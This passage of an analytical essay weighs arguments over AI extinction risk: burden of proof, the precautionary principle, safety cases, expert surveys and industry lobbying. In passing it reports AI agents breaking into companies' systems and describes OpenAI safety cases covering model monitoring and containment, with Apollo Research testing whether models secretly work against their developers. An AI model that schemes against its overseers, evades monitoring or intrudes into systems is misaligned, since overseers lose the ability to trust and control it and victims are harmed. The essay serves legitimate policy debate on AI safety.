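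Some policies help with both present and future harms. DAIR's statement attacked the pause letter but agreed with its proposal for ways to tell real media from synthetic. It also called for companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be held responsible for what their products do. An advocate can support most of this. Disclosure would help outsiders look for dangerous abilities as well as bias, and a company that has to pay for the damage when its AI agents break into computer systems has a reason to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who aren't advocates, also want companies to be liable.

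Some people on both sides have been willing to cooperate. In 2023 Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, cited a working group that thought both present harms and uncertain future ones "warrant urgent attention" (VentureBeat, *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*). Price agrees and adds that specializing too narrowly in one kind of risk could waste money.

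In other cases people have to choose. Swoboda and colleagues mention removing bias and abuse from training data, which could help people the system would otherwise treat unfairly but may do nothing to prevent a takeover. Publishing a model's design lets critics examine it but may also help a careless rival build the next one.

The hardest conflict is over open models. A company can't take back a model once it has released it for anyone to download, which is a good reason to keep the most dangerous ones closed. But keeping them closed leaves more power with a few companies, and DAIR counts that among the harms AI is already doing. Advocates of this restriction should admit this and say how they would limit the companies' power.

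## Arguing over who must prove what

The first countermeasure Yampolskiy proposes is to put the burden of proof on developers, "just like with any other product or service". He repeats in his conclusions that safety researchers don't have to show that AI may be dangerous. An advocate who answers objections one at a time, by contrast, accepts the burden of proving that AI is dangerous.

Some products do work this way. A drug company can't sell a new drug until it has convinced a regulator that the drug is safe and effective. But most products go on sale without such proof, and a person who sues over a toaster that exploded usually has to show that it was defective. Software companies have been held even less accountable, and Yampolskiy himself complains that users must click "Agree" on terms that free the developer of all responsibility.

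So he is asking governments to treat AI like a drug rather than a toaster. That may well be right, but the obvious reason to do so is that AI could do far more harm than a toaster. Shifting the burden of proof reduces how much evidence of this an advocate must give, but the advocate still has to give some.

Advocates can also demand proof of safety from someone who has no system to prove safe. Yampolskiy says that the developers are frequently the skeptics, but Pinker is a skeptic who doesn't build AI, and some of the people who do build it are among the most worried.

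### "Where is your evidence?"

Skeptics also shift the burden of proof. In 2016 Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi gave a seminar in Gothenburg that attacked Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by their colleague Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician. All three agreed that superintelligence was possible in principle but disagreed about whether people could build it within a century or so.

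Häggström (2017) states the question as a choice between two hypotheses. Either superintelligence is hard to achieve, and human technology won't reach it by 2100 except by extreme luck, or it is relatively easy, and technology could reach it by then if nothing prevents it. He sees no reason to put the whole burden of proof on one side.

According to Häggström, Lappin and Dubhashi argued as though we can assume that nobody will build a superintelligence until somebody does. They treated superintelligence like the black swan in the philosopher Karl Popper's example, where a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. When Häggström mentioned the idea of scanning a human brain and copying its structure onto faster hardware, they named one possible complication and dismissed the idea as "mere logical possibility".

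Häggström coined the term "vulgopopperianism" for the habit of using a little knowledge of Popper to put the entire burden of proof on whichever hypothesis one dislikes. To show what is wrong with this, he imagines an opponent who puts the burden on the other side. This opponent argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a provable obstacle, such as a mathematical result showing that only a hopelessly long search could find the right design. Until someone produces that obstacle, the opponent says, we should assume that superintelligence is coming. Häggström considers both positions equally arbitrary.

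He is right about that, though sharing the burden equally doesn't make the hypotheses equally likely. A skeptic can still argue that most technologies people predict for the next century don't arrive on time, but that is a reason others can examine. In an article that Yampolskiy quotes, Lappin and Dubhashi also judged the probability of the singularity to be "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future". That claim needs as much support as its opposite.

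Some skeptics ask for evidence without demanding proof. In *beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a skeptic complains that people who expect AGI soon rely on stories and improvised models, and asks for the kind of evidence that good policymaking uses. An advocate should answer this request with evidence such as METR's measurements, and admit that nobody can run a trial of an event that has never happened.

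### The black hole at CERN

Someone later asked Dubhashi on Facebook whether even a small chance of superintelligence might deserve attention, given the stakes. He replied that he and Lappin also ignored the chance that a black hole would appear at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and destroy the world.

Häggström answered that physicists had not ignored the danger. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had published strong arguments that it was tiny. Roughly, they reasoned that cosmic rays cause equally violent collisions all over the universe, yet very dense stars, which would be destroyed first, still exist. Häggström knew of no such paper about AI, only of people with a hunch that the probability was small.

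Dubhashi asked whether one has to calculate the probability of every crazy scenario before getting on with something else. The answer is clearly no, because nobody would ever finish. But Russell's answer to the remark about black holes applies here too, because people are trying to build this kind of AI. CERN is also a good example for Yampolskiy, because physicists defended the safety of their own machine in a form that critics could check.

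Häggström's argument also applies to advocates. An advocate who says that AI will kill us unless somebody proves otherwise is reasoning like his imaginary opponent, who relies on nobody having shown an obstacle.

Baum gives a better reason for not waiting. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he says the world can't safely wait for proof that superintelligence would be catastrophic, because "by the time uncertainty is eliminated, it could be too late". This argument is about when to act and leaves open whether the catastrophe is likely. It is convincing for irreversible harm, but it doesn't establish how much evidence is enough, and someone could make the same argument about any invented disaster.

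Uncertainty doesn't favor inaction either. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody could have foreseen those of fire or the printing press, and that people were right to go ahead with fire anyway. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander summarizes the conclusion as "Therefore, it'll be fine" and calls the inference a fallacy. Cowen's examples do offer some support, since they show that big inventions have mostly turned out well. But that argument relies on evidence about technology, and it would be better without the claim that nobody can know anything.

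### A standard nobody can meet

Yampolskiy wants developers to prove that their AI will be safe in every use for as long as it runs. He compares this to proving that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone, which he says is known to be impractical, and he says it is probably harder for AGI. Since he thinks the most anyone can show is a nonzero chance of safe behavior, no advanced system could meet his standard.

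He doesn't seem to accept this result. He suggests that people consider a moratorium on AGI research, similar to the one on human cloning, that would not cover other AI. He calls it temporary and says it would improve our chances of making AGI safe, whereas a ban that lasts until someone provides the proof would be permanent if the proof is impossible. He also proposes an "FDA for algorithms", after the US drug regulator, and a "Safe AI Inside" certificate for increasingly smart devices. The certificate would be pointless if no advanced device could earn it. To people who think safe AI is impossible, he replies that "not trying is the first step towards failure".

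An advocate who wants a permanent ban should say so and defend it. Otherwise a skeptic will reasonably see the demand for proof as a way to get a ban without arguing for one.

The way people manage pit bulls suggests a more workable approach. Owners use leads and muzzles, courts make them pay when the dog bites, and some countries ban the breed. These measures limit the risk without anyone having to prove that there is none.

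### What a safety case asks for

Engineers in dangerous industries have long used a standard between proof and trust, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This definition allows for some risk, and it lets a developer argue only about a particular use, such as a model running offline inside one company, without covering everything else people might do with the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to training as well as release, and treats "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk, which still requires somebody to decide which risks are acceptable.

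On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for something close to this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The document concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from the scores it gets. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

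The proposal includes some enforcement. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜 (Bu) about the guidelines, a safety case must cover how training shapes the model's behavior and how the company contains and monitors the model. Someone else then looks for flaws and writes a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Any of the senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

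The claims in a safety case have to be specific enough to test. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its own work. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether tough tests can get them to do it, whether they have tried it inside the company, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Evidence could count against a claim about any of these questions, but not against the claim that a model will be safe forever.

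A safety case can still be wrong, and the company that writes it wants to pass. The reviewers with vetoes work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the outside assessors have less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz had been kinder about the guidelines themselves in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, where he wasn't sure they would be enough but thought that carrying them out in full would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today".

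By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, doubts that rules will be enough. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames the company's culture and wants AI labs to run more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human errors.

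Many skeptics could accept a requirement like this. Someone who thinks ordinary precautions will keep AI under control loses little if a developer has to write those precautions down and let others look for gaps.

### The precautionary principle

Yampolskiy supports his demand with the precautionary principle, as worded by the bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris. Under their version, when an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm to health or the environment, people should take measures that prevent the possibility of harm, even if the causal link is unproven, or if it is weak and the harm is unlikely.

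This wording is an odd choice for someone who wants to defend the principle, because Holm and Harris used it in a 1999 critique of the principle in *Nature*, as spiked's *More sorry than safe* (2004) mentions. They objected that the principle stifles discovery. They argued that people know least about a technology's dangers before anyone has built it, so the principle would stop them at that point and prevent the experiments that might show the technology was harmless.

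This is a problem for AI, since researchers learn a lot about misbehavior from systems that misbehave. One answer is to proceed in small steps. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. Read strictly, Holm and Harris's wording would have ruled out the smaller runs too.

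Other critics think the strong version can't guide anyone. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* calls it "the principle of inaction", since almost every invention has had unforeseen harms, and some, such as aspirin, have had unforeseen benefits. In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strongest forms are incoherent because precautions carry risks too. A ban on superintelligence might prevent a takeover, but it might also stop people from building the system that would have prevented a pandemic, and the principle forbids both risks.

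Some scientists defend the principle. Times Higher Education's *Can the precautionary principle boost science and innovation?* (2002) quotes Poul Harremoës, a Danish professor who thought it could do both. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weaker version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Baum's argument requires only this version, which most of the criticisms don't affect. But it doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective.

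Critics also point out that people have often panicked about new technology. The policy analyst Adam Thierer calls these episodes technopanics and warns that they lead to rules against dangers that never appear. Yampolskiy lists "technopanic" among the insults skeptics use, yet later recommends Thierer's work as a good overview of how people inflate threats. Past false alarms are a fair reason to initially doubt a new one, but they can't show that it is false.

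### When a precaution is worth its cost

Advocates can drop the question of who has to prove what and compare costs. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L, and a precaution that costs C would lower its probability by d. The precaution is worth taking, on average, when

d × L > C

Say a company could spend $20 million on tests that cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 2%. Then d is 0.03, and the tests are worth the cost because they prevent an expected loss of $30 million. If they cut the chance only from 5% to 4%, they prevent an expected loss of $10 million and aren't worth it. A skeptic who thinks the chance was only 1% can also refuse, because even perfect tests would then prevent an expected loss of just $10 million. Evidence about the size of the risk can change the decision here.

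With a larger loss, evidence matters much less. Suppose a worldwide slowdown in AI development would cost $1 trillion, and count each life at $10 million, which is close to the figure that US agencies use:

| What the disaster would cost | L | Smallest d that justifies spending C |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 billion accident (C = $20 million) | $1 billion | 1 in 50 |
| The lives of all 8 billion people now alive (C = $1 trillion) | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 80,000 |
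| The lives of 10 quadrillion future people (C = $1 trillion) | $100 sextillion | 1 in 100 billion |

No study could show whether a slowdown changes the risk by one in 100 billion, so anyone who accepts the last row will support the slowdown regardless of the evidence about AI.

### Pascal's mugging

Skeptics call this kind of argument Pascal's mugging, a phrase Yudkowsky coined. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a far larger sum tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger replies that there must be some tiny chance he is honest, and raises the sum until it outweighs Pascal's doubt. Something has gone wrong if Pascal hands over the wallet, because the mugger has raised the sum without giving any evidence that he will pay it.

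Yampolskiy's appeal to the infinite value of the universe is an extreme form of the mugger's argument. It also defeats his purpose, because it supports hurrying as strongly as waiting. He says elsewhere that safe superintelligence might solve every other existential threat, so by the same arithmetic, any delay that slightly raises the chance of losing that solution also carries an infinite expected loss.

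The usual reply is that the comparison to Pascal's mugging doesn't fit, because advocates' probabilities aren't tiny. Carlsmith's estimate, for instance, rose above 10%. The News International reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, and adds that nobody can test such predictions. These numbers may be unreliable, but they are too high for the comparison to apply to anyone who believes them.

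Even skeptics' estimates of the risk can be high enough to justify a slowdown. The median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the risk at 0.12%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, a slowdown that cost $1 trillion and removed a tenth of that risk would prevent an expected loss of about $9.6 trillion, without counting future people.

The skeptic can answer that the slowdown would cost more than $1 trillion. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases, and a delay would postpone some of them. About 60 million people die each year. If a year's delay led to 600,000 extra deaths, 1% of that number, the slowdown would still be worth it on the skeptic's figure, because it would save an expected 960,000 lives. If the delay led to 1.2 million extra deaths, or 2%, the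 slowdown wouldn't be worth it. On Carlsmith's original 5%, removing a tenth of the risk would save an expected 40 million lives, so the slowdown would easily be worth it.

The skeptic can also question the 10% estimate. Even if it is right, a high probability of disaster doesn't show that a particular policy reduces it. Someone who is sure the risk is 10% may still have no idea whether a donation or a march changes it by one part in a thousand or one in a trillion. If the change is one in a trillion, the case for acting is again a Pascal's mugging, which relies on a tiny chance of preventing an enormous loss.

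### What is true and what to do

When a skeptic dismisses AI risk, it is often unclear whether they think the chance of catastrophe is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher raises this question about his colleagues and finds both positions unreasonable. However, an argument about the burden of proof answers only the second position.

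Arguing over the burden of proof works against someone who says, "Come back when you can prove it." That person is proposing a rule for action, and Baum's point is a good objection to the rule. So is the expected-loss calculation, provided the loss isn't so large that the probability no longer matters. Asking for a safety case works against a developer who insists that a system is safe, because the developer has made a claim and has most of the evidence.

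Shifting the burden of proof doesn't work against someone who has studied the argument and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. If this skeptic asks why an AI would seek power and the advocate replies, "Can you prove that it won't?", the advocate has changed the subject from what is true to what we should do, and has given the skeptic no reason to raise the estimate.

A commenter on *the basic argument for ai safety* separates the question of how likely superintelligence is from the question of what to do about it. The argument allows at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. The commenter first objects to the probability, arguing that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance that it arrives in the next one is very small. He then objects to the conclusion about what to do. An advocate can challenge the first objection by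 pointing out that this decade isn't like the others, since companies have never before spent so much trying to build such a system. That reply needs evidence about AI, which a rule about the burden of proof can't replace.

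## Citing experts and claiming consensus

Most people can't judge for themselves whether a training method will give an AI goals nobody intended. They can't judge whether a vaccine is safe either, so they take the word of people who can. Advocates therefore often report what experts think instead of explaining the technical argument. Skeptics do this too, sometimes citing the same experts.

### What the climate experiments found

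Part of the case for this approach comes from climate change research. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of his advice, Baum recommends building expert consensus about superintelligence and then telling people about it, because people are more likely to believe something when experts agree on it.

Psychologists have tested whether hearing about a scientific consensus changes what people believe, typically by telling them that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. The messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. The average person who saw a message therefore believed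 the facts more strongly than about 55% of the people who didn't see one, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the climate message on 10,527 people. The message slightly strengthened belief in climate change but didn't directly increase support for public action. Kahan (2017) had already pointed out in *The “Gateway Belief” Illusion* that, in an influential American experiment, people who saw the message barely differed from the control group in what they believed about the climate or wanted done about it. The later studies suggest a small effect on belief.

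Appeals to expert consensus are less useful to advocates on AI than on climate change. Climate scientists agree almost unanimously about something they have measured, but nobody can measure the risk of extinction from AI. In one public poll that compared arguments for concern, the appeal to expert opinion did worst. Advocates also can't honestly take Baum's second step unless somebody has completed the first.

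### One poll, two headlines

Etzioni and his critics drew opposite conclusions from his 2016 poll on when superintelligence would arrive. Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got answers from 80 fellows of the AAAI, all senior researchers. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two groups together to argue that 92.5% thought superintelligence was far off. His critics Dafoe and Russell left out the "never" group and counted the other 75% as expecting it to arrive eventually.

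Both sums are correct, but neither measures opinion about danger, because Etzioni didn't ask about it. His article still ran under a headline saying that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about that threat, had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll, so he was counted in Etzioni's 92.5%.

Etzioni hasn't changed his mind. In September 2026, Broad and Metz quoted him in *AI could possibly end humanity* as saying, "We are very far away." He worries much more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI escaping from one.

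### Signatures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The list of signatories is a good answer to the claim that only outsiders worry about extinction.

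The statement gives no probability, though, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it. Nobody knows how many people read it and declined, so the share who signed can't be calculated. Pollsters who used the same wording could count those who disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in July 2023, while about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did the following year.

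A September 2026 paper has a similarly impressive list of authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The collaboration between academics and people from rival companies is notable, but co-authors choose one another, and the forecast is about the speed of progress. An advocate can cite it against someone who says such systems are centuries away, but not as a finding that experts expect a catastrophe.

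### The AI Impacts surveys

Surveys of AI researchers also include those who aren't worried. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known series since 2016. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 took part. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of our species. Their median estimate was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

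The mean is much higher than the median because some people gave very large numbers. If nine people say 5% and a tenth says 100%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.5%, which is nobody's actual estimate. Advocates who quote only the mean make the typical researcher's estimate seem about three times as high as it is.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

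The median doubled in a year, which probably overstates the change because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, had already given at least 10%. The newer answers are nearly two years old and predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

Other recent surveys differ in their questions and respondents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which experts gave ratings over three rounds. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarizes a questionnaire by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers an online poll by the news site Cybernews.

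| Who answered | What they assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 272 international experts, late 2025 | 24 AI risks, each with a catastrophe such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | More than a 10% chance for 18 of the 24 |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050 | Answers from low to 60–80%, and some refused to estimate |
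| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | Whether self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years | 64% said very or somewhat plausible |

Advocates could easily misuse the first result. The study counts a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, so "experts see more than a 10% chance of catastrophe" is true by its definition but is not an estimate of extinction risk. The Cybernews poll is small, and nearly half of its respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

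### What the wording does

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents a general version of its extinction question and others a narrower version, which covered only extinction or disempowerment that happens because people can't control AI. The median answer to the narrower version was 10%, twice that of the general one, even though a particular route to disaster can't be more likely than disaster by any route. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the difference shows that a few extra words can matter as much as the change from one survey to the next.

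Answers about timing also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they said 2098.

The format of the answer may matter even more. In a study by Karger and colleagues, people first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates as "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a reasonable defense of the median, though nobody knows what AI researchers would say in the "1 in X" format.

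Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several critics of the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions, objecting that some of them asked respondents to assume that somebody will build a machine better than humans at every task. Some do, but the question with the 5% median doesn't include that assumption. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His objection is harder to answer, since two people who both say 5% may be thinking of different events.

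AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those than about extinction. So a headline saying researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity misreports their answer.

Researchers can also ask about AI risks without mentioning extinction, leaving respondents to raise it themselves. When O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio points out that this doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings, because a person can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about something else from day to day. Among AI Impacts' own respondents, for example, 83% thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared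 with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

### Who replied

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted answered its survey in 2023, and about 10% did in 2024. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried researchers are overall.

AI Impacts sensibly guarded against selection bias by paying participants and mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in its invitation. About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because it asked about extinction. The best evidence against such bias comes from the respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out the survey, and their median was also 5%.

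A rough calculation shows how much response bias could matter. Suppose that in 2024 researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. They made up 51% of respondents, but their share of the whole group would be 34% (51 out of every 149, after doubling the other 49 to 98). If they were three times as likely to reply, it would be 26%. In either case the median would fall below 10%, but a large minority would still see a serious risk.

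AI Impacts also had to decide whom to invite. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the DAIR statement, told Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation, as she does most emails from strangers, and suspects that busy senior people often do the same. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less.

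An audience that is clearly self-selected gives very different answers. Before a Harvard talk on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kestin and Soares asked the audience a similar question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. They added the assumption that AI companies would face little interference, which may have raised the figure, but the audience's interest in the subject probably mattered more.

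### Who counts as an expert

Most of the people AI Impacts surveyed know how to build AI but don't study its dangers, so Yampolskiy would call many of them the "wrong experts". Baum more kindly compares such experts to television weather forecasters, whom the public trusts on climate change although their training is in short-term weather.

Counting only safety researchers would give higher estimates, since in Field's survey they were far less likely than other researchers to call the risks overstated. But people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into safety research and may avoid building AI. Safety researchers and AI developers both have relevant knowledge, though this self-selection is a reason to discount their opinions somewhat. The usual labels also don't always separate the two groups. Yampolskiy himself describes Etzioni as an early leader in AI safety.

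Quoting people who work at the AI companies, or used to, doesn't avoid the problem, because their estimates cover different periods and conditions and so can't be averaged. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives three estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who has left both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gives no date.

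Palisade Research has released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. In his interview, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, admits that they aren't a representative sample. The interviews help explain why these people are worried, but an advocate who cites Nanda's number as proof has no good reply when a skeptic cites Etzioni's opinion.

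### Is there a consensus?

Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, thinks the surveys show the opposite of a consensus. In the December 2024 results, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, with some at 100%. He says people can usually trust a consensus, but these researchers can't agree on anything.

They do agree on a little more than that, since about three quarters gave at least 1%, which is a lot for an outcome this bad. One of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response, a serious effort to make it far less likely. Either chance does seem to justify a serious effort, but how much to sacrifice for it still depends on how likely extinction is.

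Yampolskiy claims much more agreement, but readers have noticed that his 2021 survey is inconsistent about it, using consensus as evidence against skeptics but dismissing it if it favors them. His definition of denial relies on a scientific consensus, and as evidence of one he cites open letters signed by thousands of people. But he answers the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried by saying that their opinion is irrelevant. He writes that "you don't get to vote on reality or truth", and that 2 + 2 = 5 would still be wrong if every mathematician believed it.

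The example of the mathematicians causes much of the problem, because anyone can check that 2 + 2 is 4 without a mathematician's opinion. When we can't check a claim ourselves, expert opinion is evidence, and its strength depends on what the experts know and how independently they reached their views. If Yampolskiy said this, he could give more weight to people who study the dangers of AI than to a larger number who don't, without contradicting himself.

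That would remove the contradiction, but his consensus would become fairly weak evidence. Suppose there is a 95% chance that most safety researchers would be worried if the danger were real, and an 80% chance that they would be worried even if it weren't, because worried people choose the field. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should raise that to only about 12% after learning that most safety researchers are worried, so it would be unreasonable to call someone a denier for disagreeing with them.

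Yampolskiy would do better to rely on AI researchers who don't specialize in safety, though he considers them the wrong experts. Most of AI Impacts' respondents aren't safety researchers, yet about half of them put the risk at 10% or more. This refutes the claim that AI researchers see no danger, but it doesn't show that a skeptic who has studied the arguments and puts the risk at 0.1% is wrong. That skeptic disagrees with most of the respondents, but so does Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can make superintelligence safe.

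### An accurate way to say it

An advocate might be tempted to say, "Scientists agree there's a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone." Scientists don't agree on 10%, the question included outcomes in which people survive, and most of the researchers invited never answered it. An accurate version is longer:

AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in December 2024. About half of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, while about a quarter gave 1% or less. Only about a tenth of those invited responded.

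In conversation, an advocate need only say that AI researchers disagree widely about the risk but that most of those who answer surveys don't consider it negligible. Dietterich doubts that many respondents analyzed the risk carefully before answering, and AI Impacts agrees that their forecasts aren't very reliable. The surveys are still the best evidence against the claim that nobody in the field is worried.

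They are much less useful to an advocate who wants a slowdown. In the same 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Equal shares, 34% each, chose a slower pace and a faster one.

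## Limiting misinformation and politically motivated doubt

People sometimes cast doubt on a danger to stop a law or protect their sales. Baum called this politicized skepticism, as opposed to intellectual skepticism, which aims at understanding. Advocates usually assume that the objections they answer are sincere, but a better argument won't stop politicized skeptics, because they may already agree with it.

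Politically motivated doubt differs from ordinary doubt in its purpose, so the same statement can express either. A professor who says superintelligence is centuries away may believe it and also hope that saying so will prevent regulation of her research. Baum accepts that people often have mixed motives and that this doesn't make their research worthless.

### Tobacco and climate change

In 1954 the American tobacco industry set up a research committee under C. C. Little, a well-known geneticist. The evidence that smoking caused cancer was already substantial but not yet conclusive. The industry promoted scientists who had doubts, and journalists who wanted to cover both sides then reported a debate. This helped the companies avoid lawsuits and regulation for decades without having to refute the evidence.

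Oil companies later used similar methods. Baum cites research showing that ExxonMobil expressed far more doubt about climate change in its newspaper advertisements than in its internal documents and scientific papers. This discrepancy is much better evidence of politicized skepticism than a financial motive alone, because it suggests the company knew its advertisements were misleading.

Baum thought the same strategy could work even better for AI. Many of the experts on the danger are the people who would build the technology, so they may have a conflict of interest. Companies could also quote the many academics who have honest doubts, and some of them run the search engines and social networks where people get their news.

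In 2018, though, he found only hints of it. Most of the debate looked honest, and skeptics weren't running advertising campaigns. One possible case he cited was Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company. Five years later, Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk. He may have changed his mind, but he had also left the company by then.

### The money in the 2026 elections

Eight years later, AI companies and their investors were spending heavily on politics. Much of the money went through super PACs, American groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, has $125 million from donors who include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *What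 AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as blocking state rules on AI and punishing lawmakers who push for them.

This resembles the tobacco industry's campaign, except that the advertisements hardly discuss the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and the economy, even if that meant not mentioning AI. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI and was running for Congress. Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* describes an advertisement that attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose technology immigration authorities use for deportations.

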